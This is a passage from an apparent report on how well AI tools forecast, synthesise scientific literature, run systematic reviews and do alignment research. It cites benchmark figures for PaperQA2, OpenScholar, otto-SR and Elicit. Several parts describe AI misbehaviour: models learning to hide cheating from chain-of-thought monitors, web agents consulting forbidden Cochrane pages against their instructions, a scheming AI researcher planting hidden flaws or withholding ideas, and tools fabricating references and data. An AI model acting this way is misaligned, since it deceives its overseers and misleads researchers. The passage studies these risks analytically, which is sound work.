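He was right that no test has shown AI forecasters to be accurate on questions like this. The experts' record is a weaker reason for his view. They did better at predicting what AI systems would be able to do, but a treaty depends on what two governments will agree to, which is closer to the geopolitical questions superforecasters are known for. The two AI systems also gave similar figures, which suggests that the chance looks low from public evidence, although both may have relied on the same sources.

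Campaigning for an unlikely treaty can still be worthwhile, though. Suppose campaigning raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 3%, and the treaty would prevent $1 trillion of harm. The extra 2 percentage points would be worth $20 billion, far more than the campaign would cost. If campaigning leaves the chance at 1%, it achieves nothing. The movement therefore needs to forecast the effect of its own efforts, and the language models that made such causal forecasts in Freeciv usually got the size of the effects badly wrong.

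## Can AI answer research questions from the scientific literature?

AI catastrophes have no track record, so people forecasting them rely heavily on published research. AI systems can now search that research and write an answer with references within minutes. In one test, scientists liked these answers about as much as answers written by other scientists. But the systems are much worse at finding every relevant study, and many of the references they give don't support the claims they're cited for.

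### From a question to an answer with references

Suppose a safety team asks whether training against a monitor teaches a model to hide its reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor is a second program, often another language model, that reads this reasoning and flags signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Developers could penalize the first model during training whenever the monitor flags it. The team worries that the model would keep cheating but stop writing about it.

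A language model working from memory might miss recent studies and make up references. Developers therefore connect it to a collection of papers, a method they call retrieval-augmented generation. A full system goes through eight steps:

1. A language model turns the question into search queries. Relevant papers may use terms such as "chain-of-thought monitoring" or "obfuscated reasoning", so one query is rarely enough.
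2. A search engine looks for matches in an index of papers and returns perhaps 50.
3. The system cuts the papers into passages and ranks them by how close their meaning is to the question, as some AI forecasters do with news articles. It might keep 30 passages out of several thousand.
4. A language model reads each of the 30, scores its relevance and summarizes what it adds. One summary might be that the monitor flagged 5% of answers after training instead of 40%, although the model still cheated 35% of the time.
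5. The system looks up the papers that the useful ones cite, and the papers that cite them. It can find a study this way even if the study uses none of the search terms.
6. The model drafts an answer from the best summaries.
7. It attaches a reference to each claim.
8. A model compares each claim with the passage behind its reference, and rewrites or deletes claims that the passage doesn't support.

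As in forecasting, an agent can search again with other words if its first search finds too little.

The drafting step is difficult when studies disagree. Suppose four studies find that models learn to hide their reasoning and two find that they don't, because those two used a much smaller penalty. A summary that says only that the evidence is mixed would be true but almost useless, because the team needs to know about the penalty. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) warns that common retrieval methods blend contradictory sources into a cautious summary that obscures which ones disagree.

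### Scoring the references

Suppose the finished answer makes 40 claims. It gives a reference for 36 of them, and 30 of those references support the claim. Researchers summarize this with two numbers:

Citation precision = 30 / 36 = 83%

Citation recall = 30 / 40 = 75%

Precision is the chance that a reference is good, and recall is the share of the answer that has good evidence behind it. The F1 score combines them:

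F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 79%

Deleting the six bad references but keeping the claims would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 75%. Deleting those six claims as well would raise recall to 30/34, or 88%.

The six bad references may be of two kinds. Suppose one names a paper that doesn't exist, and the other five name real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. Then the system invented 1 of its 36 references (3%), and 5 of the 35 real ones (14%) don't support their claims. A simple program can catch the invented paper by looking it up, but someone has to read the other five to catch them.

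Neither precision nor recall measures what the answer left out. An answer that missed a dozen important studies could still score 100% on both.

### PaperQA2 and the claim of superhuman synthesis

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, built PaperQA2, an agent that can search for papers, summarize passages, follow citations and write an answer, repeating steps as needed. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* that it used about 14.5 papers and cost $1 to $3 per question.

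They removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Forcing it to follow a fixed sequence made it significantly less accurate, because it could no longer change its keywords after a poor search. Removing the passage summaries also hurt its performance, but the system did even worse when a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 wrote them. Following citations helped it find the right paper more often, although the gain in correct answers could have been due to chance.

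The main test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer appears in the main text of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else. The test compared PaperQA2 with nine people who had a biology-related PhD or were studying for one. These people had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on their performance. Both they and PaperQA2 could decline a question by choosing "insufficient information".

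| | PaperQA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Declined | 21.9% | about 8% |

Over 248 questions, these rates mean that PaperQA2 would get about 164 right and 30 wrong, while the people would get about 168 right and 60 wrong. PaperQA2 was therefore "superhuman" in that it made half as many mistakes while finding about as many right answers. This is valuable to a safety team that would rather have no answer than a wrong one. But the payments encouraged people to get as many questions right as they could, so some may have guessed when unsure.

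Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to write Wikipedia-style articles on 240 human genes. Experts graded a sample of statements from these articles and the real Wikipedia pages, without knowing which were which. PaperQA2's articles had a citation precision of 86% and a recall of 83%, compared with 71% and 62% for Wikipedia. PaperQA2's articles were therefore better supported, but Wikipedia's volunteers aren't necessarily experts on each gene.

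The most demanding task was finding contradictions between papers. The system checked the claims in 93 biology papers and found an average of 2.34 claims per paper that other research contradicted. Experts who read its evidence and reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked. When experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing its reasoning, they agreed with one another 75.5% of the time but with the system only 60.4% of the time. The system's explanations may have persuaded some of the experts in the first test, although the two tests used different claims.

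The contradiction finder was also good at recognizing when there was no evidence on a question, which a safety team needs to know when choosing its next experiment. Given 42 statements that the researchers believed nobody had studied, it reported a lack of evidence for 98% of them.

### OpenScholar and the one-hour expert

LitQA2 mostly tests whether a system can find one fact in one paper. Akari Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) designed OpenScholar for questions that need several papers, such as the one about monitors. Ai2 described the design in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (November 2024) and announced the published paper in *Now in Nature* (February 2026).

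OpenScholar searches about 250 million passages from 45 million open-access papers. One model finds passages, and another ranks them. A language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, then drafts an answer, criticizes it, searches for papers to fill the gaps and revises it. Developers can replace this model with a larger one, such as GPT-4o.

To test it, the researchers collected about 3,000 questions in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. For 108 of the questions, experts wrote answers with references, taking about an hour each. Sixteen scientists compared the AI answers with the expert ones, as the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports:

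| System | How often scientists preferred it to the expert's answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |

The 51% preference rate is a tie, while 70% is a clear win for the AI. GPT-4o alone reached only 32%, so most of the improvement came from searching and revising. But the competing answers came from experts who had one hour, and the percentages measure only which answers readers preferred. The scientists found the AI answers more comprehensive and better organized. They could judge both qualities from the text, but they would notice a missing study only if they already knew about it.

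The references improved too. The researchers found that GPT-4o alone made up 78–90% of its research citations, while the University of Washington reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as the experts. But on 100 computer science questions, using OpenScholar's method raised GPT-4o's citation F1 from 0.1 to only 39.5. The score in the 40-claim example was 79, though the two aren't strictly comparable. A score of 39.5 is still too low for readers to skip checking the citations.

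Ai2 listed other weaknesses. The system sometimes cited a paper that only mentioned a method instead of the one that introduced it. When asked about large robotics models, it cited one with 307 million parameters when the largest had 55 billion. It occasionally cited papers from the language model's memory instead of from its search, and it can't read papers behind paywalls.

### Newer tools

OpenScholar's developers later included it in a broader test, *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), in which several research tools answered the same 100 computer science questions. Language models graded the long answers, partly on how well the references supported them.

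| System | Score out of 100 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA (Ai2) | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Elicit | 85.5 | – |
| SciSpace Deep Review | 84.6 | – |
| Crow (FutureHouse) | 81.1 | $0.11 |
| GPT-5 in a simple search loop | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| OpenScholar with its small model | 58.0 | $0.004 |

The OpenScholar model that had tied with experts was now almost last, though it was by far the cheapest. The leaderboard ranks only AI systems, so it doesn't show whether the best ones now beat an expert, or by how much. Ai2 built both the test and the top-ranked tool. The tool's lead, like Elicit's, came from better references.

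Finding papers was much harder than writing about them. Ai2's search tool scored 90.7 on 75 LitQA2 questions, which require finding a particular paper. It scored 39.7 on 267 more complicated computer science search requests, and its closest rival scored 26.4. Systems that had to build a table comparing a set of papers recovered only about 43% of the expected content. Bragg and colleagues concluded that comprehensive search is far from solved. Citation scores don't measure this weakness, and it is the one readers are least likely to notice.

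Many people instead use general "deep research" tools, which browse the web for several minutes and write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited such tools from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com. It split each answer into statements and used a language model to judge whether each source supported each statement. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

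No listed source supported the statement in 74.6% of cases for You.com's reports and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy of at least 40%, unless the tool attached references to very few statements. The judge's decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's decisions on 100 test cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Venkit and colleagues found that the tools tended to give one-sided answers to debate questions that hinted at a particular view. GPT-5's deep research mode gave arguments for only one side 54.7% of the time, and Microsoft Copilot did so 94.8% of the time. If the safety team asked "Why does training against a monitor make models hide their reasoning?", it might get only studies that support the question's premise. It would be wise to ask the opposite question as well and compare the answers.

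### Invented references and unsupported claims

Early language models often invented references. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's didn't exist. Many of the invented references combined real authors with made-up titles, so a reader who recognized the names might not have suspected anything.

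Systems that search before answering invent far fewer references, but many of their real references are wrong:

| Study | Systems tested | Invented references | Real references that don't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | Ten AI products with web search | 3–13% of links | Not measured |
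| Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ* | Agents answering unsolved biomedical questions | 0.7% | 15.9%, or 10.6% with a different judge |
| Venkit and colleagues | Commercial deep research tools | Not measured | 20–60% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) | Google's AI Overviews on medical questions | Not measured | About 43% of cited statements |

These rates come from different subjects and different judges, so we can't use them to rank the systems. The rate of fabricated references also depends on the field. Jeong points out that another study found that about 54% of references in AI-written mathematics were fabricated.

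Rao and colleagues counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. A few of these may have been real pages that nobody archived. Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search, but the two agents tested differed widely. Google's gave about 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or roughly 15 per report. OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two per report.

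This error is easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to under 1% for the other two models. The fix requires a capable model, however. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged as broken.

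A link checker can't catch a citation to a real paper about something else. In Jeong's example, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but its reference led to a study of eyes. Jeong suggests that such references may be more dangerous than invented ones, because readers see that the link works and trust it.

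Jeong also noticed that agents tended to stop using their search tools on the hardest questions. Blocking the tools hardly changed the score of the model most prone to this. A team asking about an unsettled question, such as the effect of training against a monitor, should therefore check that the system searched.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes calling a research agent auditable only if verifying its claims takes far less effort than producing them. The 40-claim answer might fail that standard. At five minutes per source, checking all 36 sources would take three hours, while the experts in the OpenScholar study needed only one hour to write a whole answer. The team could save time by checking only the claims that would change its decision, or by having the system show the exact passage behind each one.

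### Why AI safety literature is harder

LitQA2 covers biology, and most of AstaBench's questions about the literature cover biology or computer science. Scores on the computer science questions are a reasonable guide to how well a tool would handle AI safety papers, but some features of safety research could make the tool less reliable than those scores suggest.

Much of the important evidence isn't in papers. The main evidence against the claim that the forecasting bot FiveThirtyNine was superhuman, for example, appeared in a thread on X. OpenScholar's index contains only papers, so a system like it could find the claim and miss the thread. Several objections to ForecastBench also appeared in blog posts and forum comments. Deep research tools can read these, but they have to judge whether an anonymous comment is a serious correction or a misunderstanding.

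Second, safety researchers often publish preprints, papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Preprints are usually free to read, so paywalls matter less than in medicine, but their quality is harder to judge. PaperQA2 gives its language model each paper's journal and citation count as signs of quality, and a month-old preprint has no journal and few citations, however good it is. Researchers can also revise preprints and reports. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, withdrew its claim that the Brier Index rewards honest forecasts. A system that had saved the first version would repeat the withdrawn claim, even though its citation was accurate.

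Third, AI companies publish many results about their own models. A company may be the only one able to train a leading model against a monitor, so its report could be the best evidence on the team's question. But the company chooses which results to publish, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the experiment. The same findings may also appear in a preprint, a blog post, a forum discussion and several news stories. A system that counted these as separate sources would overstate the evidence.

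Finally, the results go out of date quickly. For example, GPT-4o made up most of its citations, while the agents in Jeong's 2026 test made up fewer than 1%. Both findings can be correct, but a review that averaged them would be wrong about both old and new systems. A study of monitors on a 2024 model may be equally misleading about a 2026 one. The answer should therefore give the model and date behind each result, so that the team can see whether two studies disagree because the systems changed.

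A test for this kind of literature would have to include these problems. Safety researchers could write questions whose answers depend on a forum post that refutes a paper, a preprint with a withdrawn claim, or a company result that no longer holds for newer models. They could then score a tool on whether it found the correction and whether its references supported its claims. They would need to replace the questions every few months because the right answers would change.

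## Can AI carry out a systematic review?

A systematic review has to find nearly every relevant study, and AI research tools are weakest at this. But AI systems now do some stages of a review about as accurately as people. The largest claims still come from the systems' developers, and outside evaluators generally advise people to check the results.

In medicine a review usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, and two or three people may read tens of thousands of titles and abstracts. The work has six stages:

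| Stage | What the reviewers do | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Fix the question, the inclusion rules and the analysis in advance | Drafts text for people to check |
| Search | Query several databases | Suggests keywords and explores the topic |
| Screening | Read abstracts, then full papers, and reject those that break the rules | Ranks papers, and sometimes decides |
| Data extraction | Copy the results and study details into a form | Fills in the form for people to check |
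| Quality judgment | Rate how far flaws in each study could bias its result | Suggests ratings |
| Pooling | Combine the results statistically | Little, because ordinary statistical software does the calculation |

Screening tools are the most mature. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of reviewers and guideline developers had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Many later abandoned their tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a tool worked.

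### Screening 10,000 abstracts

Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies that a screener keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects.

Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, and an AI system screens them with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It keeps 95 of the relevant abstracts and misses 5. It also passes 10% of the 9,900 irrelevant ones, or 990. The team now has 1,085 papers to read in full, of which about 9% are relevant. This share is low despite the system's high scores because irrelevant abstracts outnumber relevant ones 99 to 1. With 98% specificity, only 198 irrelevant abstracts would pass, and the relevant share would rise to 32%.

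A wrongly included paper costs someone perhaps ten minutes, because a person will read it and reject it. Nobody looks again at a paper the system rejected, and its absence can change the answer. In the simplest form of pooling, reviewers average the studies' results and give each a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error, so that precise studies count for more:

pooled effect = sum of (effect × weight) / sum of weights

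Suppose two small trials find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, each with a standard error of 2, and a large trial finds 1 point with a standard error of 1. The weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so the pooled effect is (2 + 2 + 1)/1.5, or 3.3 points. If the screener missed the large trial, the pooled effect would be 8 points.

People miss studies too. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone has a 13% risk of excluding a relevant study. Careful teams therefore use two people. If their mistakes were independent and they kept every study that either of them selected, they would miss 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7%, of relevant studies. Under the same assumptions, one person working with the system that finds 95% of relevant studies would miss 0.13 × 0.05,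 or about 0.7%. Real teams would miss more in both cases, because a badly written abstract can mislead both screeners.

### otto-SR and the twelve Cochrane reviews

In *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (June 2025), a team led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, claimed "superhuman performance" for otto-SR, a system that automates most of a review. It uses GPT-4.1 to screen the papers and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to extract the data.

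The developers compared it with graduate-level researchers on two tasks, as the revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports:

| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |

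Researchers used otto-SR to rerun 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international research network known for its strict reviews of health questions. Otto-SR identified 114 eligible studies among 146,276 records, while the original reviews had included 64. In a typical review, it wrongly excluded no eligible studies. With the extra studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

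The human scores are suspiciously low. The 2025 version describes the people as working in traditional pairs, yet they missed 18% of relevant studies, more than the 13% expected of one person. The five reviews may have been unusually hard to screen, or the researchers may have been less skilled than professional reviewers. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that otto-SR beats an experienced team.

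The 50 extra studies average about four per review, but the median in the 2025 version was two, so a few reviews probably supplied many of them. otto-SR was also updating the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the extra studies may have been published after the original searches. Those studies would be a reason to update reviews more often, but they wouldn't show that the original authors had missed something.

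The revised abstract drops the word "superhuman" and the claim that the system works autonomously, and it states that two people verified the screening and extraction before the final analyses. It also drops the claim that the 12 reviews took two days, a figure that would be misleading if it excluded the time spent on checking. The developers ran the tests themselves. They had not released the tool as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a University of British Columbia library page, so outsiders can't easily repeat the results.

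### Outside tests of Elicit

Elicit, a research tool that began at the nonprofit Ought, is open to anyone, and several groups outside the company have evaluated it. Lau and Golder's *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* repeated the searches for four existing reviews. Most of what Elicit returned was relevant, and it found a few studies that the original searches had not, but it missed too many studies to replace a standard search. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evaluations of these tools, reports that Elicit's results have varied when people repeated the same search, so a review that relied on its searches would be hard to repeat.

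AI tools did better at data extraction. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, compared data extracted by Elicit and ChatGPT with data extracted by two people. Both tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and F1. The tools fabricated seven of the extracted items, or 4% of the total. The researchers suggest that an AI tool could replace the second of two human extractors, with a person comparing the two sets of data and settling the differences.

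Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found more mixed results in randomized trials. Elicit extracted the same information as a human reviewer 20.7% of the time and more information 29.3% of the time. In the remaining half, its answer matched only partly or differed. Neither Lau and Golder nor Bianchi and colleagues declared a conflict of interest.

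People also make mistakes when extracting data for reviews. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the items people extract contain errors, although most are minor, such as rounding. An invented number is worse than a badly rounded one, so an equal error rate wouldn't by itself make AI extraction as safe as human extraction.

Some published reviews already use Elicit to extract information from papers. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review of services for people who inject drugs, used Elicit to answer fixed questions about each uploaded paper. One of three reviewers then checked everything Elicit had extracted.

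### The newest comparisons

Some products skip the stages of a systematic review and give only a conclusion. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a Princeton test of about 9,100 questions from Cochrane reviews. AI agents had to search the web and write a conclusion, which the researchers compared with Cochrane's, fact by fact. At first, many agents looked up the Cochrane review, although their instructions forbade it. After the researchers blocked those pages, the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 score of 0.337 out of 1.

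The score may be a little harsh, because an agent that found newer studies than Cochrane had could lose marks for a correct conclusion. o3 was also no longer a leading model by late 2026. But Jung's team also tested products that could read the Cochrane reviews, and these did badly too. OpenEvidence, which is marketed to doctors, covered about half of Cochrane's facts, and 50.8% of its conclusions contradicted Cochrane at least once, as did 56.3% of those from Google's AI Overviews.

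AI has looked much stronger at spotting flaws in individual studies. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report from November 2026, covers a preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors that researchers planted in papers on clinical trials, compared with 27% for 607 human reviewers in a 2008 experiment. The human reviewers weren't told to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. The figures also measure only sensitivity, so they don't account for false alarms.

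Tests inside real reviews are more informative. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by Claude and verified by a person with data extracted by people working as usual, across six ongoing reviews. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced the data judged the differences, but they still needed subjective judgment to classify errors. The researchers also struggled to track working time consistently, so claims about time savings are hard to confirm. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the research institute RTI International funded the study.

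Cochrane's CESAR project uses this approach on a larger scale. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a plan to compare human-only, partly automated and fully automated abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Researchers can drop a failing tool partway through and add a new one, as in some drug trials. They also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the answers change.

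A screening tool fails if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper bound of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. One limit for extraction is that at most 3% of items may contain errors serious enough to lead to a wrong conclusion.

Ten to fifteen reviews may be too few to apply the screening rule strictly. If a tool's true miss rate is 10%, it would probably need to be tested on about 100 relevant studies before the confidence interval for its recall fell below 95%. The 12 reviews that otto-SR reran had originally included only 64.

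Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, fund CESAR. Cochrane picked two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. Gartlehner disclosed that his employer, RTI International, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and said he had no personal interest in either tool. In September, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later that year, but it had published none by early December.

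### What Cochrane allows

Flemyng and colleagues wrote their position statement for Cochrane and three other organizations that publish systematic reviews. It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review. They remain responsible for the result, and must keep people in charge of the process and report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study is eligible.

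More detailed guidance from March 2026, known as RAISE, sorts uses of AI by how much checking they need. In the excerpt Cochrane published, agents such as Elicit are acceptable for exploring a topic but not for a review's formal search. Language models may draft a protocol if a person checks it. For some other uses, authors must validate the tool within their own review.

Validating the system can take most of the effort it was meant to save. In the example with 10,000 abstracts, suppose the team labels a random 1,000 by hand to check the system. That sample will contain about 10 of the 100 relevant studies. If the system misses 25 of the 100, there is about a 7% chance that the sample will include none of those 25 and the system will look perfect. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss if the system misses only 5, the team would need to label about 4,500 abstracts.

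Farhad Shokraneh, who studies systematic reviews at Oxford and Bristol, complained to The New Republic that the guidance doesn't explain how to follow it. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told the magazine that many uses were still exploratory and that reviewers lacked "the evidence base for a blanket roll-out" of any tool.

### Would this work for AI safety?

AI safety doesn't yet seem to have a systematic review in which AI did the screening or extraction under rules like these. The closest example may be the RAND review of AGI forecasts, which language models mostly drafted under human direction, but drafting a review is a different task from showing that its search missed nothing.

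Screening should transfer best to AI safety. A safety team could write inclusion rules, have a person and an AI system apply them separately, and keep every paper that either one selects. It could test the system on papers that earlier surveys cite, which takes less work than labelling thousands of random abstracts, although well-known papers are probably easier to recognize than obscure ones. Searching would be harder because no single database covers the relevant forum posts and company reports.

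Judging the quality of AI safety studies would require new tools. otto-SR rated studies with checklists written for randomized trials, observational studies and diagnostic tests. Its ratings agreed closely with the reference ratings on the first two and less well on the third. A safety reviewer would ask other questions, such as whether the researchers tried more than one prompt or whether a company published only the experiments that made its model look good. The AI Search Evidence Wiki reports that language models may help people with simple checklists, but that the benefit falls sharply when an appraisal needs complex judgment about context.

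Pooling results is the stage least likely to transfer to AI safety research. Suppose three studies test whether training against a monitor teaches a model to hide its reasoning. One measures how often the monitor flags an answer, another measures how often human readers spot the cheating, and the third rates the honesty of the model's reasoning from 1 to 5. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, even if the AI system copied each one perfectly. Laser AI's developers describe a similar limit in medicine. In slides for the US National Academies, they write that drug-industry reviews are more repeatable than reviews comparing treatments, in which the patients, outcomes and study designs vary. They also write that Laser AI isn't meant to be a fully automated reviewer.

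A team could still list the results side by side without averaging them. With enough computing power, it could also repeat all three monitor experiments on one model, measure cheating the same way each time, and pool the new results. Medical reviewers can rarely do the equivalent, because repeating three drug trials on the same patients would be expensive. If the experiments used a leading company's unreleased model, though, only that company could repeat them.

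## Can AI do safety research itself?

A safety team that finds three incompatible studies of monitors could ask AI agents to rerun the experiments, and later to design better ones. Agents can already do the practical work, from writing code to drafting the paper. In 2026 their alignment research was good when an automatic test could score every attempt, but poor when they had to judge what was worth trying and when to start again.

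### The plan for an automated alignment researcher

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. This was a less ambitious goal than solving the whole alignment problem. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, so he thought automating the work would let organizations make progress by using more computing power.

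OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023 with a new "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. OpenAI said it would put 20% of its computing power into the effort, but it broke up the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. The wiki page *Jan Leike* lists him as head of alignment at Anthropic.

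OpenAI has since broadened its goal. *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 to work on both deep learning and alignment. The same system would therefore help make models more capable as well as safer.

### Why checking has to be cheap

Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that for many tasks, including alignment research, judging work is easier than producing it. If he is right, a few people could supervise many AI systems doing research.

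Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week, and one person needs 40 hours to produce a useful result. Working alone, they produce ten a week. If they spend their time checking AI results at four hours each, they can check 100 a week, and if 20% of those are useful they get 20. In general, if checking takes c hours and a share q of the AI's results are useful, each useful result costs

c / q

hours of human time. Here that is 4 / 0.2 = 20 hours, half of what the team needed before. If only 5% of the results were useful, each would cost 80 hours, and the team would do better without the AI.

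Checkers also make mistakes. If they accept every useful result and a tenth of the useless ones, then when 20 of every 100 results are useful, they accept 20 useful results and 8 useless ones. When only 5 are useful, they accept 5 useful results and 9 or 10 useless ones, so most of the results they accept would be useless.

Running more AI researchers achieves nothing once all ten people are busy checking. This has started to happen with ordinary programming at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called it an example of Amdahl's law. If people still do a share s of the work and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

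1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If checking takes 20% of the work and people still do it at the same speed, AI that does the other 80% ten times faster makes the whole job about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster. Safety research can therefore grow with computing power only if computers also do most of the checking.

### Which research can people check?

Leike argued that if people can't recognize a good alignment proposal, they couldn't adopt one from a human researcher either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why AI work may still be harder to judge. People usually know something about how a colleague works and can be fairly sure the colleague is trying to find the truth. With an AI system, they may have only the finished research to judge.

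He compares this to a police investigator hearing an alibi. If the story is detailed and consistent, the investigator will probably believe it, partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't invent anything so good. The same story from a far cleverer suspect would be much weaker evidence.

How much this matters depends on the type of research:

| Type of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
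|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Ask whether the experiment was sound and what else its explanation predicts | Testing whether training against a monitor hides cheating |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether the overall case for a model's safety is convincing |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science. People have a good record of judging physics and biology, and researchers can run experiments on AI models at computer speed and look inside the models. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and futurists have argued for a long time without settling much, and nobody can test a plan for controlling superintelligent AI before such AI exists.

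His solution is to automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. Researchers could take recent results in string theory that an AI system has never seen and test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the system's help. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps readers find them. They could also ask AI systems to forecast events that happen after their training data ends, as the live forecasting contests do.

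These methods may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained online workers could judge a new string theory paper, even if they divided it into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. Human experts might be equally unable to judge research done by AI that was far above their level. But automated alignment research only has to match the best human experts to be useful, and experts should find work at that level easier to check.

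Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less optimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that AI agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

Using more agents wouldn't necessarily expose a mistake, because they may all make the same one, as repeated forecasts from one model often share errors. For example, ten agents that used the same flawed test for deception would all write equally reassuring reports.

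### What if the AI researcher is untrustworthy?

An AI doing safety research might also deliberately work against its developers to gain power, which alignment researchers call scheming. It could put hidden flaws in its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith points out that a company's review process might catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss flaws the employee was trying to hide. Developers would therefore need much stricter checks, and even perfect checks couldn't reveal good research the AI had chosen not to produce.

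Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and the first models able to do alignment research might not scheme either. If they did, developers might be able to detect and prevent it. He considers it very dangerous to use a scheming model, even with tight limits on what it can do, and would look for another plan first, such as slowing AI development. If developers did use one, he thinks they should expect to get safe work only on questions where they can check the answers thoroughly, which rules out most conceptual research.

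### Ten problems with a score

Researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley tested automated alignment research on problems where results are easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including flattery, deception, invented facts and leaking private information. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten, so a program could score every attempt.

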